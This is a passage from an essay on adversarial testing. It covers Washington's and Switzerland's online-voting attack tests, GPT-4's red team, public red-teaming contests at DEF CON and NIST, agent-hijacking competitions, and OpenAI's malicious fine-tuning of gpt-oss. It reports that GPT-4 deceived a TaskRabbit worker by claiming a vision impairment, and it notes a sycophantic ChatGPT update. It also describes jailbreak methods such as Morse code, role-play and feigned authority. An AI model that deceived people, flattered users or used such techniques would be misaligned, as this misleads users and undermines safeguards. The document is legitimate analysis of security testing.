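The team removed its traces from the server's logs but deliberately left one clue by making the page that thanked people for voting play the University of Michigan's fight song. Officials shut the system down only after about 36 hours, apparently alerted by a mailing-list email that read, "does anyone know what tune they play for successful voters?" Their intrusion-detection device had missed the attack because they had not set it up to read encrypted traffic.

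The board ended the test five days early, citing "usability issues", and dropped its plan to accept ballots online that November. Overseas voters could still download a blank ballot, but had to print it and return it by post.

The test worked, though with some luck. The board announced the final start date only three days ahead, and the server's logs recorded just a handful of simple attacks by anyone other than the Michigan team. Wolchok and colleagues suspect that unclear legal protection also kept people away. A safe harbour (a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from being sued, prosecuted or banned) might have attracted more people. If the Michigan team had been busy that week, the mock election could well have ended without a serious attack, and the board might have taken that as evidence that the system was safe.

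Wolchok and colleagues also argue that the test should not have been necessary. In 2004, computer scientists had reviewed the design of SERVE, an earlier American scheme for overseas voters, without attacking a working version. They recommended shutting it down because of weaknesses in the internet and in home computers that no voting software could fix. Washington's board went ahead six years later despite such warnings, and stopped only after a team had changed votes in its system. This is a good argument for demonstrating attacks even when experts already know roughly what the result will be.

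### The Swiss intrusion test

In Switzerland, regions called cantons run the country's votes, and some already offered online voting. Since 2016, four had used a system from Swiss Post that let voters check whether their own vote had arrived as intended. In 2019 Swiss Post was preparing a successor, built with the Spanish company Scytl, that would add "complete verifiability", meaning auditors could check that the count included every vote, unaltered, even if someone had tampered with part of the system.

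Swiss law required an accredited body to certify the new system before its first use and required the source code to be public, according to *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019* by the Swiss Federal Chancellery, which authorises online voting in federal votes. The federal government and the cantons had also agreed in 2017 to hold a public intrusion test, in which anyone could register to attack the system, and they contributed 250,000 francs towards it.

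Swiss Post released the code on 7 February 2019 and ran the test from 25 February to 24 March. About 3,200 people from 137 countries took part, according to Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019), but that figure exaggerates the effort. Only 822 people requested the voting cards for the mock vote, according to PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system*, which draws on the final report of the firm that oversaw the test. Only 80 people reported anything.

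Those 80 submitted 173 findings. The organisers confirmed 16, all in the lowest category, and paid about $2,000 in total, although the top reward for manipulating votes undetected was 50,000 francs. Nobody broke into the electronic ballot box. People who read the source code, however, had submitted 84 findings by the end of March, and Swiss Post classed three of them as critical.

### A proof that anyone with the secret could forge

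Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague published the first critical flaw on 12 March, halfway through the intrusion test. It concerned the step that keeps votes secret, in which a series of servers each shuffle and re-encrypt the votes so that nobody can connect a vote with a voter. A dishonest server could replace votes during the shuffle, so each server has to prove mathematically that the votes coming out are the same as those that went in.

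*Ceci n’est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) explains that this proof depends on "commitments". A commitment is like a sealed envelope. The server fixes a number without showing it, and when it opens the envelope later, everyone can see that the number hasn't changed. In the simplest version, the server commits to a number *a* by publishing H^r × G^a, where H and G are public values and *r* is a random number that hides *a*.

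The seal holds only if nobody knows how G and H are related. Suppose the server knows a number *e* for which G = H^e. It can then open the same envelope to show any other number, *b*, because

H^r × G^a = H^(r + e(a − b)) × G^b

In the Swiss code, each server chose its own public values by a method that also produced the secret relation. Nothing proved that the server had deleted the secret. A dishonest operator could keep it, replace votes, and still issue a proof that every auditor would accept. Lewis and colleagues attached forged proofs to their paper so that readers could see them pass the official check. The remedy was to generate the public values by a method that others could verify.

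An outsider would have had to gain control of a server before using this flaw, and the Chancellery pointed out that the flaw itself did not let anyone into the system. However, complete verifiability was supposed to protect voters against dishonest insiders, and it failed to do so. Thomas Haines in Norway and Rolf Haenni in Bern found the same error independently, so noticing it doesn't seem to have taken exceptional luck. Lewis and colleagues thought well-meaning programmers could easily have made the mistake, though they had no evidence about whether it was deliberate.

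Several earlier checks had not prevented the flaw. The code came with a statement that the system had passed the tests the law required. Scytl also had a formal proof of security, but it assumed that the shuffle was sound. Swissinfo's *Hackers uncover ‘significant’ flaw in Swiss Post e-voting* reports that Swiss Post admitted the error had come to light in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Vallor's fictional games company failed in the same way.

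A second flaw let a dishonest server forge the proof that it had decrypted votes correctly. Lewis, Pereira and Teague, in *How not to prove your election outcome*, warned that such a server could use the flaw to turn valid votes into nonsense that nobody would count.

One of the critical errors also affected the older system, which Thurgau, Neuchâtel, Fribourg and Basel-Stadt had already been using for three years when the public review found it. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019* traces the error to the part that lets voters check their own votes. Swiss Post ruled out any past manipulation, saying an attack would have produced invalid votes that officials would have noticed when they decrypted the ballot box.

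### The terms of access

Lewis, Pereira and Teague had never signed up to see the code. Signing up would have meant accepting Swiss Post's *Electronic Voting Solution Source Code Access Agreement*, which required researchers to report every flaw confidentially. They could publish only after Swiss Post or Scytl had acknowledged the report and 45 days had passed since the last message exchanged, and the companies could extend this wait. The companies alone decided whether a flaw needed correcting. Researchers also had to avoid anything intended to damage the companies' reputation. Neither organisations nor people acting as employees could register, which seems to exclude a university team working in its professional capacity.

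The waiting period mattered because the test was short. Someone who reported a flaw on the day the code appeared could not have published it before 24 March, the last day of the intrusion test, and any further email would have restarted the waiting period. A flaw reported on 12 March could not have been published before 26 April, about three weeks before the next federal vote.

The three researchers instead downloaded an unofficial copy of the code and asked people with official access to confirm that it was genuine. *Reseach into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System*, published by Lewis's organisation, Open Privacy, explains that this allowed them to inform the public without the risk of being silenced. They took some legal risk, since the agreement warned of civil or criminal liability for unauthorised copying. Swiss Post still paid a reward for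 the findings, and Open Privacy received a share of 2,500 francs.

There is a reasonable case for asking researchers to wait when a system is already in use, because early publication can help an attacker before the maker has repaired it. Scytl's software also ran online voting in New South Wales, Australia, where officials had to install an emergency patch during an election. But no real voter had yet used the new Swiss system, so a long silence about it would mainly have protected the two companies. Swiss Post might have withdrawn the system after a confidential report too, though its record since 2017 gives little reason to count on that.

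Swiss Post has since relaxed its rules. In 2021 it published all the core components of a redesigned system. It aims to make access "as simple as possible" for independent experts, according to its *FAQ Answers to frequently asked questions and definition of terms*.

### Withdrawal, redesign and return

On 29 March 2019, Swiss Post announced that no canton would be able to use its system in the 19 May vote. The Chancellery began to review how it licensed and certified such systems. In June the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, suspended its plan to make online voting a regular way to vote.

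The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Media releases* describe the system's slow return. Officials spent 2020 consulting Swiss and foreign experts, and in July 2021 they commissioned an independent examination of the new version. The examiners reported in April 2022 that Swiss Post had greatly improved the system but still had substantial work to do. New legal requirements took effect that July. In March 2023, the government allowed Basel-Stadt, St Gallen and Thurgau to resume trials with a limited part of the electorate, beginning with the vote in June. The country had gone four years without the system, a long delay, but otherwise it would have counted votes with a proof that an insider could forge.

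Swiss Post has continued public attack tests and has run a standing bug bounty since 2021. It now offers up to 50,000 francs for a critical flaw and up to 250,000 for manipulating votes without detection, according to Swiss Post's *The key facts about the 2024 e-voting hacker test*. SwissCommunity's *Swiss Post's e-voting system passes another test* (2022) reported that about 3,400 testers made some 60,000 attacks in 2022 and found no security gap.

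The latest test, in July 2026, produced more findings. According to Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026), hackers submitted 85 reports, of which Swiss Post confirmed six and paid 38,000 francs for them. The worst bug could have made the voting server unavailable but could not have altered votes. These results are mildly reassuring, but nobody broke into the electronic ballot box in the 2019 intrusion test either, even though the code contained three critical errors. The continuing review of the code is therefore probably more valuable than the intrusion tests.

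The most serious recent failure came in the federal vote of 8 March 2026, when Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 electronic votes, mostly from citizens living abroad. No attack is known to have caused the failure. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) reported that all the keys to the electronic ballot box had failed. The keys were on three USB sticks, and Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026) asks whether the cause was a glitch or sabotage. The lost votes made up less than 4% of those cast in the canton and would not have changed any result. Basel-Stadt suspended its e-voting trial until the end of December, and the public prosecutor opened criminal proceedings, according to Slashdot's *Swiss E-Voting Pilot Can't Count 2,048 Ballots After USB Keys Fail*.

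The Chancellery let the other cantons continue. St Gallen, Graubünden and Thurgau reviewed their procedures and received permission for the June vote. In September the government also allowed Neuchâtel to use the system from November, as ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral donne son feu vert aux essais de vote électronique* (2026) reported.

### Why the findings led to cancellation

Stanford's panel could raise a concern about a project but then had to negotiate over what it meant. There was little to negotiate in these two cases, because everyone involved agreed that a voting system fails if someone can change votes unnoticed, and the attackers could show it happening. But a test also has to use the right definition of failure. The Swiss system passed the intrusion test, which measured whether anyone could get in, but failed the legal standard, which was whether auditors would detect manipulation.

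Officials also can't quietly move an election date, so they had to decide by then whether the system was fit to use. Washington left too little time for this. Its test was due to end three days before real voters were to log in, and officials would have struggled to assess a subtler finding in that time.

Publishing the findings made them hard to ignore. Washington had made its code public, and the Michigan team was free to describe its attack. The researchers in Switzerland could discuss their findings freely only because they had refused the official terms.

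Finally, someone in each place had the power to cancel and was in a position to use it. Washington's board ran the election and had no product to sell. Swiss Post did have one, but it needed the government's permission to offer online voting in a federal vote. People in both places could still vote by post, so voting could go ahead without the online system. A company whose whole business depends on a launch would find the same decision much harder.

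### What the attackers could not test

The rules of the Swiss test barred testers from attacking the cantons or the printers that produced voting papers, and testers earned nothing for breaking into voters' own devices or tricking people with fake messages. Swiss Federal Chancellery staff argued that a public test could not realistically simulate such human errors and that there were better ways to control those risks. Their defence is reasonable but limited, because the Basel failure arose in a canton's own preparations for the count, which the 2019 testers were not allowed to attack.

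Neither test could detect coercion or show officials how common it is. Someone who votes at home may have a relative or an employer watching, and even a perfectly secure server would record that vote correctly. Online voting did not create this problem, since postal voting has the same weakness.

The testers also could not measure public trust. After the Basel failure, Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today* reported fears of a lasting loss of confidence, although no result had changed. People may also trust an insecure system, as Washington's voters might have done if the test had not exposed its flaws.

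The Swiss government held a separate consultation on the political question of whether the country should vote online at all. Most respondents supported online voting in general but thought it too early to make it a regular channel. Swiss Federal Chancellery releases give this as the reason for the June 2019 decision, while Open Privacy says the government cited the researchers' disclosures. Both reasons probably mattered, since respondents who had just read about forged proofs had good reason to want more time.

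## Red-teaming GPT-4 and the public exercises that followed

Failures are much harder to identify in a large language model, which learns to write from huge quantities of text, than in a voting system. People use these models for thousands of purposes, and a paragraph that is harmless in a thriller may be dangerous as advice. OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, nonetheless recruited outside experts to attack its GPT-4 model before releasing it in March 2023.

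Newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4, so its testers' findings are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The red-teaming exercise is still worth studying because OpenAI described it in some detail, and because the organisers of later exercises tried to correct several of its weaknesses.

### The experts and their task

Most of what the public knows about the exercise comes from the *GPT-4 System Card*, the document in which OpenAI reported how it tested the model and what it found. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting testers the same month. More than 50 experts took part, including specialists in chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, economics, education and healthcare, and researchers on fairness and on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

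The experts tested early versions of the model. One, which OpenAI calls GPT-4-early, followed instructions but had few safeguards. OpenAI first guessed where the risks were highest, then had the experts probe those areas, added safeguards and tested again.

OpenAI admitted that its choice of testers was lopsided. The testers tended to have advanced degrees or industry experience, and most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought this had probably influenced which risks they noticed, favouring those that academics and AI firms already worried about. It also said that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans to release the model.

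### What they found

The weapons specialists put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines. GPT-4 shortened their research, sometimes by several hours, without making it less accurate, and they expected it to be most useful to people without scientific training. It also gave vague or wrong answers, particularly when asked for instructions with many steps, and the specialists could not get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to build such a weapon, because that would also take materials and equipment that are hard to get.

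One tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools, including a literature search, a synthesis planner and a check of suppliers' stock. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the model used these tools to find similar compounds that anyone could try to buy. The tester ordered one. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home, and OpenAI could not say whether this was a mistake. The drug was a harmless choice, but the same procedure could find substitutes for a dangerous compound.

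The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers, acquire money and avoid being shut down, and found it ineffective at all three. In one of ARC's tasks, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to ask for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

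ARC did not have the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. It also could not give the model extra training for the task. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version with this training before anyone could reliably judge the released model, but the company released GPT-4 before that happened.

Testers also found that GPT-4, with a human editor, could rival human propagandists in many areas. It wrote convincing phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) if it had background on the target, but it was poor at building working attacks on software. Some versions gave evasive answers when testers asked whether women should be allowed to vote.

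OpenAI also recruited forecasters with good track records to predict whether the launch would speed up the race between AI developers. They expected that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would slow the race. OpenAI cited concern about speeding up the race as one reason it had already spent six months on safety work, but it did not delay the launch by a further six months. This forecast was the part of the exercise closest to Beard's question of whether to go ahead at all, though it concerned only the timing.

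### What OpenAI changed, and what remained

Some of the testers' attacks went directly into the model's training. OpenAI's main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that would rank highly. This made GPT-4 safer but also too cautious in places, so OpenAI added a finer control:

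1. OpenAI collected prompts, including some that the red team had written, and sorted them into harmful and harmless requests.
2. GPT-4 answered them.
3. Another copy of GPT-4 compared each answer with a written set of rules and classified it, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe reply.
4. Training then rewarded the model for refusing the harmful requests and for answering the harmless ones.

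OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for forbidden content. On a standard set of sentence openings, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These improvements are large, but they reflect other differences between the two models and the combined effect of all OpenAI's safety measures, so they don't show how much the red team contributed.

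The card's examples are mixed. GPT-4-early suggested ways to kill as many people as possible with one dollar, and the released version refused. But the released version still wrote an antisemitic sentence for someone who wanted to get past Twitter's moderators, and it wrote a program for scoring attractiveness by race and gender, though with a warning. It also remained vulnerable to "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI had designed and tested most of the safeguards in English and from an American point of view, and it described them as "limited" and, in some cases, "brittle".

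### Two predictions and what followed

Jailbreaks continued, as OpenAI had expected. In a later addition to the card, the company thanked a software engineer, Shane Jones, for showing that GPT-4 sometimes accepted requests in Morse code that it refused in English. Users could get pictures this way from DALL-E 3, an image generator OpenAI released several months after GPT-4. A red team can't try every way of phrasing a request, so the testers deserve little blame for this sort of failure.

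The second prediction concerned sycophancy, the tendency of models to repeat a user's preferred answer back to them. The GPT-4 System Card mentions this tendency in a footnote and adds that it can get worse as models grow. The card also warns at length that people may come to trust a model too much. OpenAI therefore knew about the risk in general terms, but it still released a ChatGPT update that flattered users and had to withdraw it in April 2025.

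### DEF CON, August 2023

A far larger and less specialised crowd attacked eight language models at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised the contest with White House support. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the developers as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. The organisers wanted people the companies would not normally employ as testers. Their slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report that SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states.

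Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with the models, according to the organisers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Participants worked in 50-minute sessions and chose from 21 tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to claim that it was a licensed therapist. KQED reported that they earned 20 points for getting a model to make a false claim about a historical figure or event, and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group of people.

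The credit card task was especially popular. It attracted more than 2,000 submissions, and over a thousand of them succeeded, according to *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief by Friedler, Singh and colleagues from the research institute Data & Society, which had people at the event. The brief gives no success rates for the other tasks, so the credit card task may not have been the easiest.

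Judges accepted about half of all submissions, according to Friedler and colleagues, but the total is uncertain. The brief reports more than 1,000 submissions for each of the 21 tasks, or over 21,000 in all, while the organisers counted only about 17,000 conversations. Unless many people submitted the same conversation for more than one task, one of these figures must be wrong.

The organisers' most useful finding was that the most successful strategies looked much like ordinary use. People asked the model to play a role or write a story, or they wrote as if they were an authority on the subject, and the model agreed with them even when they were wrong. The organisers concluded in OODA Loop that well-meaning users could do the same by accident, because people naturally mention their opinions and circumstances when they chat. They also found that the models did not make aggressive users more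 extreme. The models mostly matched the user's tone, which could still reinforce the user's views, and in a few cases they calmed the exchange.

The contest could not show which company's model was safest. The published conversations did not identify the developers, and some companies entered research models with little safety training while others entered complete products with extra filters.

### The government exercise of October 2024

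Humane Intelligence then worked with the US government on a two-stage exercise. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes it from the organisers' side. The first stage was part of a pilot programme at the standards agency NIST. It took place online and was open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser get its facts wrong, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

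For the second stage, the organisers chose testers from the 30 highest scorers and brought them to a conference on machine learning and information security in October 2024. There, the testers attacked AI products for office work that four developers had submitted. They also judged whether NIST's list of generative AI risks, which the government was recommending to others, was useful for red-teaming.

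According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers spent two days on the exercise and found 139 new ways round the products' safeguards. The public never saw the results. One participant confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and added that the report had been due in January 2025, the month the US presidency changed hands. WIRED made the story public that August. The claim of political pressure rests on press reports and the timing, so it is plausible but not proven.

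Kennedy and colleagues describe how the exercise worked, but they call the government partner "undisclosed" and do not list the vulnerabilities. Customers of the four developers therefore could not use the results to decide what to buy, and other developers could not check their own products for the same faults. The researchers who found the flaw in the Swiss voting system, by contrast, had made it public.

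### The charge of security theatre

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Michael Feffer and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, applies the term "security theatre" to AI red-teaming. The term means precautions that make people feel safer without protecting them much. The paper compares six exercises, one held at DEF CON and the others on GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

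The exercises were all called red-teaming, but they differed widely. Some developers ran a single round, while others ran repeated rounds. One team looked for threats to national security, while others looked for anything "harmful". Two efforts continued for six or seven months before release, whereas members of the public and paid online workers typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task. Testers with little time also kept attacking the same weak spots because those produced results quickly.

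Reporting was just as uneven. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, although one developer released all 38,961 of its testers' attacks. None of the organisers disclosed the full cost. Developers often didn't report how they had dealt with the problems, so it was hard for outsiders to tell whether the fixes had worked. No developer decided against releasing its model as a result of these exercises, though all six found faults.

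That last finding is not necessarily damning, because developers may have repaired the worst faults, and the DEF CON organisers had no say over any company's release. Feffer and colleagues offer another explanation. An internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of its conflicting interests, while outsiders might recommend it but have no power to enforce it. The published record isn't enough to tell which explanation applies to which company.

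They also report that in all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They mostly object to how policymakers use the term. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 mentioned red-teaming eight times without specifying which faults to look for, who should look for them, or what should happen afterwards. A company can satisfy such a requirement with almost any test, so on this point the charge that red-teaming is theatre seems fair.

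### The harms a tester cannot see

Friedler and colleagues make a different criticism. They think red-teaming works when everyone can recognise a fault, such as the model revealing the credit card number, but works badly for a quality such as fairness, because people will disagree about whether the same answer is fair. The harm may also depend on where an organisation uses the system and on whom, which a tester cannot see. They add that the DEF CON organisers fixed the 21 tasks in advance, so the contest could not uncover a kind of harm nobody had thought of.

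OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that its testing had concentrated on how the model portrayed groups of people, rather than on how it might affect the distribution of jobs, loans or other opportunities. Anyone using the model for such decisions would have to test those effects themselves. According to CSET's *OpenAI's Red Team*, Heather Frase, one of the GPT-4 testers, told the Financial Times that "things behave differently once they're actually in use", and she wanted a public register of incidents, similar to those for consumer fraud.

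The organisers of public exercises have a partial answer. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded Humane Intelligence, argued in ITPro Today that events such as DEF CON gather a wider range of views than a professional red team. Kennedy and colleagues add that developers' teams tend to use the company's categories of harm, which may omit harms that users would name. They also say that general lists of risks fit few real situations, and they see large groups of ordinary residents as a remedy for both problems.

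The case for public red-teaming is convincing for harms that a person can recognise on reading an answer, such as an insult that only speakers of a certain language would catch. It is much weaker for harms that build up over months or come from an employer's use of the system. An exercise that gives 2,000 people 50 minutes each produces only short encounters with the system.

### Violet teaming

Aviv Ovadya, who was also on the GPT-4 red team, argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* (2023) that a model such as GPT-4 also puts things outside the system at risk, including public trust and the institutions that depend on it. In security, a blue team defends the system that the red team attacks, but no change to the model can fully protect those institutions or public trust. In Ovadya's "violet teaming", testers would also use the technology itself to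 build defences for the institutions, such as tools that detect fraud or manipulation, as far as possible before release.

He also thought that neither companies nor unrestricted public access should determine the limits on a model. He proposed assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, paid for their time, and had advised Meta on small trials of this kind in five countries. Titus and Russell took up violet teaming in *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), where it means making social benefit part of a system's design from the start.

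*Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot workshop that seems to be the first practical trial of the method. Experts in biology, AI, security and government worked in groups of four or five on an imaginary AI system for biosurveillance, the continuous testing of people and the environment for germs. They spent about an hour proposing the most useful capabilities, an hour playing a well-funded group of attackers and planning how to misuse them, and an hour working out how a government agency could introduce them safely.

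Policy debates at the time concentrated on AI that might help someone design a worse pathogen, but the groups in the attackers' session found that these particular capabilities would have made such a plan slower and more complicated. An attacker would do better to feed the system false data and hide a real outbreak among false alarms. One group's defence was to have officials telephone the laboratory before acting on any alarming result, which software engineers looking only at the AI model would probably not have suggested.

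Batalis and colleagues present these as observations from one workshop that they designed and ran. They did not compare violet teaming with an ordinary red team, and nobody built the system, so there is no evidence yet that the method makes a product safer. They recommend it mainly for technologies that people want regardless of the risk, or that someone will introduce anyway. The groups had good reason to look for ways to make the system work. That helps when the system is needed, but it also makes the method unlikely to conclude that nobody should build it.

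### How practice had changed by 2026

Developers and researchers now automate much of the attacking. DeepMind had already used language models to attack Gopher, and of the 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 42 combined human effort with AI, for instance by using one model to write prompts that might make another misbehave. In computer security, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* describes automated systems that test defences continuously rather than at set intervals. Automated systems can make far more attempts than people, but they need a definition of success. In the early experiments, the programs that judged whether answers were offensive were trained on existing collections of examples, so they recognised only the kinds of offence found there.

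Testers also attack agents, which are AI models that use tools to act on a person's behalf, for example by reading email or running code. The security company Gray Swan (2025) recorded 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 models in a contest held in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. About 62,000 of them, or 3.4%, worked. Even at that low rate, an attacker who can keep trying could still succeed.

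Another Gray Swan contest tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the NIST centre that studies AI security, reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, with at least one success against each model. More capable models were not always harder to hijack. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but rarely the other way round, so a tester with limited time might do best to start with the most resistant models.

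The GPT-4 testers had recognised early that tools would make a model more dangerous. Their published chemistry example involved a user who gave the model a harmful task, so it would not have prepared anyone for a hijacking, in which the user is the victim.

The 2024 contest at DEF CON changed what counted as a result from a successful prompt to a written report. A report takes longer to produce, but it gives the developer something to check and fix. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 participants examined a single open model, OLMo, and wrote 200 reports on behaviour outside its documented purpose. The organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* welcomed the greater rigour.

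Singapore's government tried to correct the Western bias that OpenAI had admitted to. It held a challenge with Humane Intelligence in late 2024 that covered nine countries and their languages, because existing efforts were "mostly Western-focused", as the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) put it. Kennedy and colleagues say the exercise supplied data for new standard tests. Several of these researchers worked for the organisers, so this is a favourable account, but the need is real because a tester who speaks only English can't tell whether a model's joke in another language is an insult.

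Researchers have also begun to study the testers. For Data & Society's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a team conducted 26 interviews and observed three public events to learn whose interests red-teaming protects and who decides that a model's behaviour is a problem. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI*, the team concluded that red-teaming can achieve more while a system is being developed than after it is built. OpenAI's experts started after GPT-4's main training, when the company had already decided what kind of system to build, but they could still influence which requests it refused.

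## Training a model for misuse before publishing it: OpenAI's gpt-oss

After launching GPT-4, OpenAI could still change which requests the model refused, because users could reach it only through the company's own service. OpenAI gave up that control with gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, which users could run privately and retrain. Before publishing it, OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss to see how dangerous they could make it in biology and cyberattacks, a test that is the closest counterpart in AI to loading an aircraft wing until it breaks.

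### Why counting refusals is not enough

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer of an open-weight model permanently loses these options. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily.

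Developers of earlier open models estimated the possible harm by counting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that refusal rates describe only the released version. In their own tests, the released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After they retrained it, it scored above the approximate level of human experts.

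### The attacker OpenAI imagined

The severity of the test depended on how strong an attacker OpenAI chose to imitate. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled group that could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They played that attacker by applying OpenAI's most effective training methods to the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking. OpenAI did not release any of these versions and published only an outline of the method.

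The researchers compared the scores with two baselines. The first was o3, a closed OpenAI model. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be close to but below that level, and was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. The second baseline was a set of three open models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which represented what attackers could already download.

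The framework also tracks the danger of AI that improves itself. Wallace and colleagues left this out because they thought gpt-oss was not close to a high level. The exercise was therefore much narrower than ethical red-teaming.

### What the retrained model could do

Retraining raised the model's biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. On OpenAI's four main tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It also did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI, and on average the retrained model did about as well as o3. Wallace and colleagues conclude that it performed below o3 overall, which fits OpenAI's tests better than SecureBio's.

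The retrained model was generally stronger than rival open models, and on SecureBio's tests it scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model. OpenAI had not retrained the rivals, so the real difference was probably smaller. On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might extend what people could do in biology with open models, but only slightly.

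Retraining the model for hacking raised its score on professional-level security puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack on any of OpenAI's five simulated computer networks without hints. The gpt-oss model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, used tools clumsily and gave up on promising approaches too soon. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker might make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

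OpenAI compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with o3's, so its study doesn't show whether gpt-oss gave attackers more help than existing open models did. Later figures from NIST's CAISI suggest that it may have. On two hacking tests, gpt-oss scored 42.2 and 49.5, while DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 36.0 and 35.5. These figures cover only one of the three open models in OpenAI's biology comparison, but OpenAI should have addressed how gpt-oss compared with open models on hacking when it argued for release.

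### How OpenAI decided to release it

OpenAI had two grounds for releasing gpt-oss. Even after its researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, it performed roughly at or below the level of a closed model that the company did not rate as High. It also seemed to add little to what open models already offered. Wallace and colleagues therefore judged the added risk small, and they write that their results contributed to the decision to release. OpenAI did not publish a score that would have stopped the release. It described its judgement as "a holistic process" that also takes into account likely attackers and available safeguards.

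METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, was among the outside reviewers. Its staff read an early draft of the study, a description of the training material, and records from a trial run on another OpenAI model. They made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's own table shows eight adopted, including five of the six that METR had marked as urgent. METR classed the sixth as partly addressed, which may explain the difference.

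Some of this advice made the test stricter. METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, a test of spotting errors in laboratory protocols, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not outperformed the experts. OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, reran all the models, and gave the retrained model more practice in spotting protocol errors.

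The partly addressed recommendation, METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model High, was probably the most important. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning limits set in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore know roughly how hard OpenAI pushed gpt-oss, but not what limit the model was supposed to stay under. With the 777's wing, both Boeing's engineers and their regulator knew in advance what load it had to bear.

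OpenAI also limited the reviewers to recommending changes to the test that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could make within 14 business days. They had no say in what OpenAI did with the result, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication and had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the final study. METR states that its conclusions did not change.

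### A baseline that rises with each release

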